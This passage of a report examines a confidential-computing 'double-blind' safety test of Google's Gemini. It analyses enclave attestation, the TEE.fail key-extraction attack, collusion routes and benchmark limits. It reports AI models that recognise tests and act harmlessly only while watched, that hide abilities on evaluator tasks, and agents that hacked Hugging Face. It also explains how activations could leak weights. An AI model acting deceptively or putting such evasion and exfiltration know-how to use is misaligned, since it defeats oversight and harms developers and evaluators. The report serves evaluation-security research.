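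If any of these is false, Google may have a way to read the prompts. Even if they are all true, Google might still learn something from the machine's timing or from AVERI's confidential report.

### The secrets in the chips

Intel and NVIDIA vouch that the chip keys are secret. The outside security study closest to the pilot's hardware is CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). CENSUS had early access to Google's A3 machines, the series used in the pilot, and investigated whether a customer could verify both the Intel processor and the H100. It studied the keys, signatures and measurements but did not try to break into the hardware.

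The attestation worked much as the manufacturers describe. But CENSUS pointed out that Intel keeps one of the two secrets fused into each processor and can derive the processor's provisioning certification key. That key certifies the key that signs attestation reports, so Intel could alter a report and sign it again, and every certificate would still appear valid. CENSUS considered this unlikely because Intel would have to act maliciously.

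A forged report would be little use to Intel alone, because AVERI's prompts go to a machine in Google's data centre. Intel would need Google to divert them to an unprotected machine, and Trask and colleagues consider this kind of collusion unlikely.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is more cautious. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that the technology is not meant to withstand a dishonest manufacturer, a compromised supply chain or a state powerful enough to coerce a supplier. It adds that keys have leaked through hardware attacks and weak cryptography. When ANSSI wrote the paper, none of the main enclave platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products.

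### Physical attacks on the server

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access to a server can extract the certification key from its Intel processor without Intel's help. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for a secure enclave.) They extracted the key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

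The researchers could use the stolen key to sign attestation reports for software running with no protection. The forged reports could come from a machine other than the one whose key was stolen. An evaluator who accepts any up-to-date Intel processor therefore depends on the keys of all such processors having stayed secret, including processors the evaluator never uses.

The attack also defeated NVIDIA's attestation. Chuang and colleagues passed off a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, while running the work on unprotected hardware. CENSUS had described the underlying weakness six months earlier. A GPU's report covers its firmware but does not show that the driver communicating with it can be trusted. A customer has to check that through the CPU's attestation, so if an attacker can forge the CPU's report, a genuine GPU report proves very little.

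Securing the attestation keys would not be enough to stop such attacks, because the researchers also extracted an ordinary program's private key directly from its enclave, without forging a report. Recovering the text of a prompt might be harder than extracting a key.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server processor. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth and fifth generations and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. The pilot uses Google's A3 machines, which according to CENSUS have fourth-generation processors, known as Sapphire Rapids. These processors are therefore on Intel's list, though nothing suggests that anyone has attacked a Google server in this way.

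Intel said in its notice that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope after the research. AMD took the same position, SecurityWeek reported in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Switching to AMD would not have helped, since the researchers also extracted keys from its newest server processors.

The position makes some sense, because manufacturers design these enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the machines. But here the operator was Google, so AVERI was relying on Google to protect the server from Google itself. Chuang and colleagues state the general rule in their poster: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

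A software update cannot solve the problem. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update. In their 2026 poster, the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future and suggest two workarounds. Customers can check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe hands. These checks would help against a stranger with a stolen key, but would not protect AVERI from the company that runs the data centre.

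### Who checked the machine

In the pilot, a Google service checked the attestation, so Google vouches for the third premise. CENSUS showed that an evaluator can check the attestation without such a service. Its staff took the processor's signed report, downloaded Intel's public certificates and verified the signatures themselves. This takes more work, but AVERI would have had to trust Google for one less thing.

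CENSUS also used Intel's checking service and found a bug in it, which it reported to Intel. CENSUS advises customers to compare the service's token with the original report, because otherwise they are trusting the service and not the hardware. An evaluator who replaced Google's service with Intel's would have to take the same precaution.

Even a diligent checker could not fully inspect some parts of the machine. CENSUS reproduced the expected measurement of Google's startup firmware but could not read the source code, which Google had not released. It rebuilt the Intel program that signs attestation reports and got a matching hash, but found no way to do the same for the TDX module, which keeps the hypervisor out of the enclave. ANSSI concluded in 2025 that attesting every step of a confidential virtual machine's startup was "impossible to perform on current cloud offerings".

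### Flaws in the agreed software

Several organisations vouch for the software, because it includes Intel's security module, Google's system image, NVIDIA's driver and OpenMined's PySyft. None of the published security reviews covers the whole combination.

Before Intel released the first version of TDX, Google Project Zero (2023), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reviewed it with Google Cloud and Intel. They confirmed ten vulnerabilities in the code on which Intel based TDX for the fourth-generation Xeon, the type of processor used in the pilot.

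A second review in 2025 examined a newer version of the module. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* says it concentrated on two features, one that moves a running enclave to another machine and one that runs virtual machines inside an enclave. Google's engineers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help look for flaws. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reported that they found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, and that Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities. One of the five would have let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely.

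Such findings show that experts are looking for flaws and that Intel repairs them, but also that features added after an expert review can introduce serious new flaws. Whether this is reassuring depends partly on who the opponent is. The company that runs the hypervisor is best placed to exploit a flaw like the hypervisor takeover, and in the pilot that company was Google. Google reported what it found, which is evidence of good faith, but an evaluator who regards Google as a possible opponent would still want someone else to look for flaws.

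NCC Group, the security company that Google hired in 2025, did not fill this gap. Pey and colleagues found no major vulnerabilities in Confidential Space, but TDX itself was out of scope and their test system did not include a GPU. Two of their low-severity findings matter more for an evaluator than for most customers:

- The operating system's kernel lacked several protections that would make it harder to attack from a compromised hypervisor.
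- A program that fetches settings for the launcher lacked common defences against memory errors. It was written in C++, a language in which such errors are easy to make.

The hypervisor deserves this attention because, as ANSSI explains, an ordinary kernel is designed on the assumption that its hardware is not malicious. Inside an enclave, the hypervisor emulates some of that hardware and can send the kernel malicious input. Most cloud customers can reasonably consider such an attack unlikely because they do not suspect their provider. But AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from the company that controls the hypervisor, so the weakness should be rated as more serious for AVERI.

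Pey and colleagues' favourable conclusion about trust in Google also concerned a different arrangement, in which Intel's service checked the machine and Amazon's cloud held the secret data and the keys to it. They reasoned that someone who took over Intel's service would still need an accomplice inside Google. That protects well against outsiders, but much less well when Google itself wants the data.

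### The unchecked code and AVERI's own computers

Only Google vouches for the part of its code that AVERI could not inspect. This is the weakest of the six premises because Google could leak the prompts through that code without attacking a chip, forging a signature or involving Intel.

The participants have to trust AVERI's own assurances about its security. Neither MINT nor Trask and colleagues describe where AVERI kept the prompts and decrypted answers. MLCommons and the companies that wrote the prompts may also have copies, which the enclave does not protect.

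Trask and colleagues tell each party to run the PySyft client in a Python session, and give Google Colab as an example. Colab is an online programming service that normally runs on Google's computers. If an evaluator uploaded its prompts from there, they would be in readable form on an ordinary Google machine before they reached the enclave, and the evaluator would be checking the attestation on a computer that Google controls. An evaluator can avoid this by using its own computer, and nothing indicates that AVERI or the Singapore AI Safety Institute used Colab.

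### When the cloud company is also the model owner

Trask and colleagues' central assumption is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not collude against the customer, and ANSSI states the same condition. This fits the usual case, in which a hospital or bank rents a computer from a company that has no particular use for the customer's data. The manufacturer has even less use for the data, and colluding would be a large risk for both companies, with little to gain.

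In the pilot, AVERI was hiding its data from Google, which was also the cloud provider. Google owned the model and the server, wrote the system image and signed the attestation token. The table shows who would have to take part for Google to obtain the prompts, both in the pilot and in a hypothetical test of the same model on a neutral company's cloud.

| Way of obtaining the prompts | On a neutral cloud | On Google Cloud |
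|---|---|---|
| Forging the processor's report with Intel's help | Google, the cloud company and Intel | Google and Intel |
| Attacking the server physically | Google and the cloud company | Google |
| Issuing a false token from the cloud's checking service | Google and the cloud company | Google |
| Sending the prompts out through unchecked code | Google, unless someone else blocks the connection | Google |

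Only the first route fits the assumption that two companies would have to collude. *TEE.fail* undermined this assumption for any cloud by showing that an operator with physical access can obtain a key without the manufacturer's cooperation. On a neutral cloud, the operator would still have to pass the prompts to Google, whereas in the pilot Google would not have needed a second company to get them.

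It is too strong to say that Google "cannot" see the prompts, because their secrecy depends on Google not attacking the server, issuing a false token or hiding a leak in its code. Someone who trusts Google not to have done these things can conclude that it did not see the prompts, but not that it was unable to.

ANSSI advises users not to rely on confidential computing if they consider the cloud provider untrusted or potentially hostile. It recommends that they find a provider they trust, or use dedicated hardware in a place whose physical security they control.

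### The case for trusting Google anyway

Google would have had little to gain from cheating, because the prompts tested a small model that was already a year old. Google also sells confidential computing to customers who pay for the assurance that it can't read their data. If it emerged that Google had broken into an enclave on its own cloud, that business would suffer as well as the benchmark's credibility.

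An enclave also does not replace a contract. Google can promise not to look at or use the prompts, and if it broke into the enclave, it would find it hard to claim that it did so by mistake. Trask and colleagues mention legal agreements but do not publish their terms, so it is unclear what Google promised AVERI or what penalty it would face for breaking its promise.

Cheating would also carry some risk of discovery. Google would have to sign a false statement or keep quiet about what its code did. A physical attack would need people with the right skills and access to the data centre, any of whom might talk. In an ordinary API test, one wrong logging setting could expose the test prompts. Even ANSSI recommends switching on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, because they make several kinds of attack harder.

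This is a convincing case that the pilot was safer than an API test. The enclave protects well against forgotten logs, curious employees and intruders in Google's cloud. All three are probably more likely than a decision by Google's management to steal a benchmark.

The argument is weaker if Google decides to cheat. A report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, and AVERI would see nothing unusual during the test. It would find out only through a whistle-blower, a later audit or a suspicious improvement in the model's score. Google's reputation and contracts are reasons to believe that it would not cheat, but they also apply to an API test with zero logging, so an evaluator who found them sufficient would have less need for an enclave.

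Google's incentives could also change with the stakes. Suppose a government institute tested an unreleased flagship model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a bad result could delay the launch. Knowing the questions in advance would then be very useful to Google. The argument that Google lacks a motive would therefore be weakest in the sensitive tests where the method is supposed to matter most.

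### Why the weights depend on fewer outsiders

Isaac and colleagues also claim that the evaluator cannot see Gemini's weights. The same argument supports this claim with the parties' roles reversed, but Google can vouch for most of the premises itself.

| What has to be true | Who vouches for it to AVERI | Who vouches for it to Google |
|---|---|---|
| The chips' keys are secret | Intel and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA, though Google can confirm where the machine is |
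| Nobody has attacked the server physically | Google | Google |
| The attestation check was honest | Google | Google |
| The agreed software has no exploitable flaw | Intel, NVIDIA, Google and OpenMined | Mainly OpenMined |
| The other side's code leaks nothing | Google, for the part AVERI could not inspect | Google's own reviewers |
| The owner of the secret has kept it safe elsewhere | AVERI | Google |

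AVERI could rely on itself for only the last of these six. Google could rely on itself for four, and the other two posed less danger to Google.

Google had less need to trust the chips because the server was in its own data centre. In theory, a thief with a stolen Intel key could pose as an enclave and receive the weights, but Google could confirm where it was sending them without relying on Intel's certificate. AVERI had no physical access to the server and did not control the hypervisor, so it could not have used most of the known attacks on TDX.

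The main danger to the weights came from software. AVERI might have found a flaw in PySyft that let it read files it wasn't allowed to see, or written evaluation code that hid the weights in the results. Google could guard against both by reading PySyft, which is open-source, and by refusing to approve suspicious code. Google depended on OpenMined for the quality of PySyft but, unlike AVERI, did not have to accept code it had not inspected.

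An ordinary API test already hides the weights from AVERI, so Google did not need an enclave for that. The pilot put outside software on the same machine as the model, which an API test does not do, and this exposed Google to slightly more risk than usual. The enclave mainly helped Google indirectly, by giving evaluators a better reason to send secret prompts to a Google machine. It also made the weights harder to steal for anyone, including Google's own staff, who broke into the hypervisor.

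Both sides put confidential material in the same enclave, but one side also owned the infrastructure it ran on, so the term "double-blind" suggests a symmetry that the pilot did not have.

### What hosting the test elsewhere would change

Running the enclave on another company's cloud, as OpenMined's 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, would restore much of the protection that Trask and colleagues' assumption is supposed to provide. Google would no longer have physical access to the server or control the checking service. A neutral operator could also block every outgoing connection except the evaluator's, which would make it much harder for unchecked code to send prompts to Google.

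Running the test on another company's GPU would put Google at risk, because its weights would sit unencrypted in that GPU's memory. The large cloud companies that could host such a test include Google's competitors. Google might accept the risk for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it would be much harder to accept for an unreleased flagship model.

Putting the server in AVERI's office would reverse the problem, because AVERI would then have physical access to a machine containing the weights. The equipment for the *TEE.fail* attack costs less than many laptops. Keeping the server on neutral premises, under cameras that both sides could watch, would be fairer, but someone would have to pay for the hardware and guard it, and both sides would have to trust them.

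A smaller change would be to leave the server with Google but have someone else do the checking. ANSSI recommends that a party other than the cloud provider verify the attestation and release the decryption keys, or that users do this themselves. It warns that the whole system then stops if either organisation's service fails. That would be a minor drawback for a benchmark that runs once, though a serious one for a hospital's daily work. AVERI could have verified Intel's signature on its own computer and withheld the key to its prompts until the check passed. A false Google token could not then have unlocked the prompts, but Google would still have had physical access to the server and unchecked code running inside it.

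## What a score from such a test does and does not show

Even if Google never saw the prompts, AVERI's result could be a poor guide to how safely Gemini behaves. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence links the test to the claim. In the pilot, the claim might be that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely helps people do harm, and the test was a selection of unused AILuminate prompts. Keeping the prompts secret removes one possible flaw in the link between the test and the claim, that the model might have trained on those prompts.

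### What secret prompts achieve

The enclave probably did little to make the pilot's own scores more accurate. Google had released the tested model a year earlier, no model had ever processed the AILuminate prompts, and answering prompts doesn't change a model's weights. If AVERI had sent the prompts through the ordinary API, Google would have received a copy too late to train the tested model on them, so the score would have been just as free of contamination.

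The main benefit comes from reusing the prompts. AVERI can put the same questions to a newer Gemini and be fairly confident that any improvement is real. With new prompts each time, it could not easily tell whether the model had improved or the prompts were easier.

Keeping test prompts secret does not show that a model wasn't trained on similar ones. AILuminate has practice prompts as well as hidden ones, so developers know roughly what kind of request to expect. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often "teach to the test" with substitute data even when the test itself has not leaked.

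In a safety test, this is not always a fault, because a model that refuses to help make a weapon after training on a thousand similar requests may really be safer. The score misleads if the model learned to refuse only requests worded like AILuminate's. An evaluator could check this by rewording the prompts, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did with their mathematics problems, and seeing whether the model still refuses.

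### What the prompts measure

MLCommons warns that "performing well on the benchmark does not mean that your model is safe", only that the test found no critical weakness. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, but real conversations often aren't. For example, someone might approach a dangerous subject gradually over twenty messages. MLCommons also reports considerable variance, partly because any benchmark includes only a small selection of the endless possible prompts.

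The effect of a small selection is easy to calculate. Suppose the prompts are a random sample from some larger collection, and the model fails on a share f of that collection. It then passes all n prompts in the test with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

f_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score, f_max, is about 0.3% for 1,000 prompts and about 3% for 100. If those 100 prompts cover five hazards equally, each hazard has only 20 prompts, and a perfect score on one hazard is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% for that hazard.

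AVERI's prompts covered at least five kinds of hazard, and MINT describes the quantitative part of its report to Google as small-scale, so the margins of error may have been wide however well Gemini did. Those margins also assume that the prompts were chosen at random, and Trask and colleagues do not say how AVERI chose them.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in testing and act differently once in use. Hiding the prompts does not prevent this, because a model can recognise a test by its style without having seen the questions, and AILuminate's clear-cut prompts may be fairly easy to recognise. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem, in which AI systems and the companies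 that build them learn what evaluators look for and adapt to it.

Keeping the test tasks secret protects against deliberate training on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building such checks into AI hardware, gives the example of a developer who trains a model to behave safely, or to hide its abilities, only on the evaluator's tasks. A developer who has never seen those tasks can't target them this precisely.

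### Is "double-blind" the right name?

Drug trials use blinding to keep people's expectations from affecting the result, since a doctor who hopes a drug works may record a doubtful improvement as a real one. AVERI's staff knew they were grading a Google model, so they were not blind in the scientific sense.

The name "double-blind" can be defended as describing what the two parties hide from each other. Academic peer review is a closer precedent than medicine, since authors and reviewers in double-blind review do not know each other's names. But peer review hides identities and reveals the content, while the pilot did the opposite. The objection to the name seems stronger than the defense, because many readers will assume that a double-blind test protects against biased grading. "Mutually confidential" would have avoided this confusion.

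The difference matters because grading a safety test takes judgement. For example, a grader may have to decide whether an answer about a dangerous chemical breaks the rules if it leaves out the quantities. A grader who distrusts Google might say yes, and one who wants the partnership to continue might say no. Nothing suggests that AVERI's staff leaned either way. Bias could also affect which prompts AVERI chose and which findings the participants published, and blind grading would not prevent that.

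Hiding the model's identity from the graders would be quite easy. One AVERI employee could give the same prompts to several open-weight models on AVERI's own computers, mix their answers with Gemini's, remove the names and give the answers to colleagues to grade. The graders might still recognise a model's style. A model might also name itself in an answer, though a program could search the answers for model names.

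Hiding the model's identity from AVERI as an organisation would be harder, because AVERI has to reach an agreement with Google and review its code. But Google could load two of its models into the enclave, which could pick one at random for each prompt and reveal its choices only after AVERI had submitted its grades. AVERI could then compare the two models without knowing which was which, though it would know that both were Google's. Both sides could read the few lines of code that made the random choice.

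### Is the tested model the one customers use?

The startup measurements left out the weights, so attestation alone does not show which model AVERI tested. The same software could have run a more cautious version of Gemini, and the signed report would have looked the same. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), Tinfoil's account of its work with Pour Demain, states that enclaves let auditors know they are testing the correct weights. An enclave can identify the weights it received if its software hashes them, but someone still has to establish that those are the correct ones.

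A published hash of the weights would help. *Attestable Audits* sets out a way to link a test result to the service that customers use:

1. The developer sends encrypted weights into an enclave, which decrypts them and calculates their hash.
2. The enclave runs the benchmark and signs a statement containing the hash of the weights, the hashes of the benchmark and its code, and the result.
3. It publishes this statement in a public log.
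4. When the developer later offers the model to customers, it loads the weights into another enclave. This enclave hashes them and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log.
5. Each customer receives a signed statement linking the answer to the tested weights and their score.

Publishing the hash would make every update to the model visible without exposing the weights. Each update would need a new test.

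The pilot could probably have included the first three steps with little extra code. Trask and colleagues do not mention a hash of the weights. The fourth step is much harder, because Google would have to serve its ordinary customers from enclaves. Even without that step, a published hash would commit Google to a particular file, and an auditor with access to Google's servers could later check whether Google was using the same file to serve customers.

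AVERI could also make a rougher comparison without Google's help by sending harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public API. Because answers vary from run to run, it would have to compare many of them statistically. The comparison would detect an obviously different model, but perhaps not one that differed only in how it handled dangerous requests.

Companies also save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. In the system that *Attestable Audits* describes, an enclave can quantise the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. *Attestable Audits* says this lets a developer offer the full model while convincing others that a test of the smaller one is "a valid approximation". The signed statement proves that one version came from the other, but not that they behave alike.

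The paper's measurements suggest some caution. Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights got 51.4% of the answers right on MMLU in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. Much of the gap came from answers the grading program could not read, and without those the 4-bit version scored 57.4%. The two setups also allowed different lengths of text. On a separate safety test, the rates of toxic answers were almost identical, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but with only 500 prompts the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

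Even with identical weights, a model can behave differently in a product than in the test. A company may add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may also add filters, separate programs that block certain prompts or answers. Trask and colleagues say very little about how the tested setup compared with the one customers use.

| Part of the service | How it could change a safety score | What Trask and colleagues disclose |
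|---|---|---|
| Version of the weights | An update can make the model more or less cautious | The model's name |
| Quantisation | Rounding the weights can change some answers | Google sent in "uncompressed" weights; nothing about the customers' version |
| System prompt | Instructions can make refusals more or less likely | Nothing |
| Filters | A filter can stop a dangerous answer that the model would otherwise give | Nothing |
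| Temperature | More randomness makes unusual answers more common | Nothing |
| Hardware | Tiny rounding differences can tip a close choice between two words | One H100 for the test; nothing about the customers' hardware |

It is therefore hard to say whether AVERI's result would make the product look safer or less safe than it is. If AVERI tested the model without filters, an app that has them may be safer than the result suggests. A business that uses the API with its own system prompt may get less cautious answers than those tested. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least state the purpose of a test, its method and the model's specifications. The pilot's participants have published the method in some detail, but almost nothing about the model's configuration.

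### Models too large for one GPU

Confidential mode can already handle much larger models than the pilot's. In the test McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, across eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. At one byte per weight, the model needs more than nine times the memory of the pilot's single H100. A year earlier, *Attestable Audits* had listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology.

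The largest models need several machines, so Trask and colleagues plan to move on to clusters. Each machine would have to prove what it was running before the others sent it anything. A single compromised machine might expose its share of the weights, and perhaps enough intermediate values for an attacker to reconstruct prompts.

They also plan to use "deferred execution frameworks that mask internal model architecture", but don't explain how these would work. In deferred execution, a program generally lists all its calculations before carrying any of them out. This might make the allow-list easier to enforce than with ordinary Python code, because software could check each operation on the list without showing it to the evaluator.

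### Agents that need tools or the internet

An agent is a model that does things by running commands, visiting websites or using other software. Testing agents conflicts with the basic design of the enclave, which protects secrets by restricting what leaves it, because an agent may need to send messages out to do its job. If an evaluator asked an agent to investigate how someone might obtain a dangerous substance, its web searches would reveal much of the task, and in a test of Gemini those searches might well go to Google, the model's developer.

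Evaluators could avoid this by putting the agent's surroundings inside the enclave too. A hacking test could use a small network of simulated computers, and a research test could use saved copies of websites. This would not work for tasks that depend on live information or real online services. The allow-list would also need to let the agent write files and start programs, since it can do very little otherwise. The tools would probably need a separate compartment with no outside connection, which the agent could use freely.

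Agents also produce long records that somebody has to interpret. MINT describes how three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining an incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigators used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the messages between the agents. In a double-blind test, the developer could not see such transcripts, so it could not easily help the evaluator tell a dangerous action from a software fault.

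These problems affect cybersecurity evaluations, one of the main uses Isaac and colleagues have in mind, because testing whether a model can break into a computer usually requires letting it try. The pilot's prompts about cyberattacks tested what Gemini would write, not whether it could carry out an attack.

### Tests that inspect a model's internals

AVERI had black-box access, meaning it could send prompts and study the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding framework, defines white-box access as access to the model's weights, architecture and full activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. Gray-box access lies between the two. The framework predicts that deeper access will become more important as evaluators reach the limits of what they can learn from answers. Apollo Research argues the same because of evaluation awareness.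 A model that recognises a test might give safe answers while its activations show signs of what it is hiding.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a way to provide such access inside an enclave. The design combines the kind of hardware protection used in the pilot with a standard interface, which would give evaluators useful signals from inside the model without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit, which would limit how much information they could take away. The goal is to detect abilities that a model suppresses, hidden mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that remains after a developer tried to remove it.

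The controlled exit is needed because activations contain far more information than text. Suppose each layer of a small model passes on 2,000 16-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits, for every token. A thousand 200-token answers would produce 6.4 billion bits from one layer, compared with about 3.6 million bits for the text. A model with a billion 8-bit weights contains only 8 billion bits, so malicious code could use one layer's activations to smuggle out most of the model in a single test.

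An evaluator might not even need malicious code. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to give another list, y = Wx. If the evaluator could record x and y for 2,000 sufficiently different tokens, it could arrange the recordings as the columns of two square matrices, X and Y, and calculate

W = YX⁻¹.

Rounding the result would still let the evaluator learn much of what the developer wanted to hide, so an interface has to return something less detailed, such as a yes-or-no answer on whether a particular pattern appeared.

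According to the ICML paper, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but its interface still has to be built and tested. The paper describes three ways of dividing trust between the parties and suggests starting with a pilot facility of limited scope. The parts of the method that Google and AVERI tried are therefore the more mature ones.

In Pour Demain's work, McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% when vllm-lens was recording its activations. Most of the extra delay arose because vllm-lens copies out activations between steps, which prevents the processor from sending its commands to the GPU as a single package. In another set of timings, sending the commands separately without vllm-lens raised the slowdown from 11.1% to 33.1%, and adding vllm-lens raised it to 38.3%. A tool designed for enclaves could avoid some of this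 delay by slowing down only the layers it inspects. Even the present delay would be acceptable for most evaluations.

Access to the finished model's internals doesn't show how it developed during training. According to MINT, Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of a model and its training data, because signs of deception might appear during training and then disappear from view. Apollo suggests using machines that the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave them. An enclave could also help, but the evaluator would need a way to confirm that the developer's training records were genuine and complete.

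### Access, evidence and audit rules

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make outside evaluations useful now that key AI companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. The title's distinction applies to the pilot because AVERI gained an unusual kind of access, but without a published score nobody else can use the test as evidence about Gemini. An evaluator turns access into evidence by saying what it set out to measure, testing the right version of the model and reporting enough for others to judge the result. The parties could agree on these things before the test without revealing any prompts or weights.

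According to MINT, AVERI links the pilot to two sets of rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. From January 1, 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Such an audit is much broader than a benchmark, because it must examine whether the company follows the required procedures. A double-blind test could supply some of the evidence,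 but it cannot show how a company responds to a bad result or protects its models from theft. MINT also reports that AVERI's Carly Tryens criticised such rules for demanding security and privacy with little guidance on how to achieve them.

No other double-blind test of a proprietary model appears to have become public between the August announcement and early December 2026. OpenMined has invited other institutions that build or evaluate such models to get in touch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a broader gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that have been put into practice. Money may be part of the difficulty, since AVERI worked on the pilot unpaid and regular tests would need steady funding. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pool its funding, or that companies could pay for audits without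 being allowed to choose their auditors.
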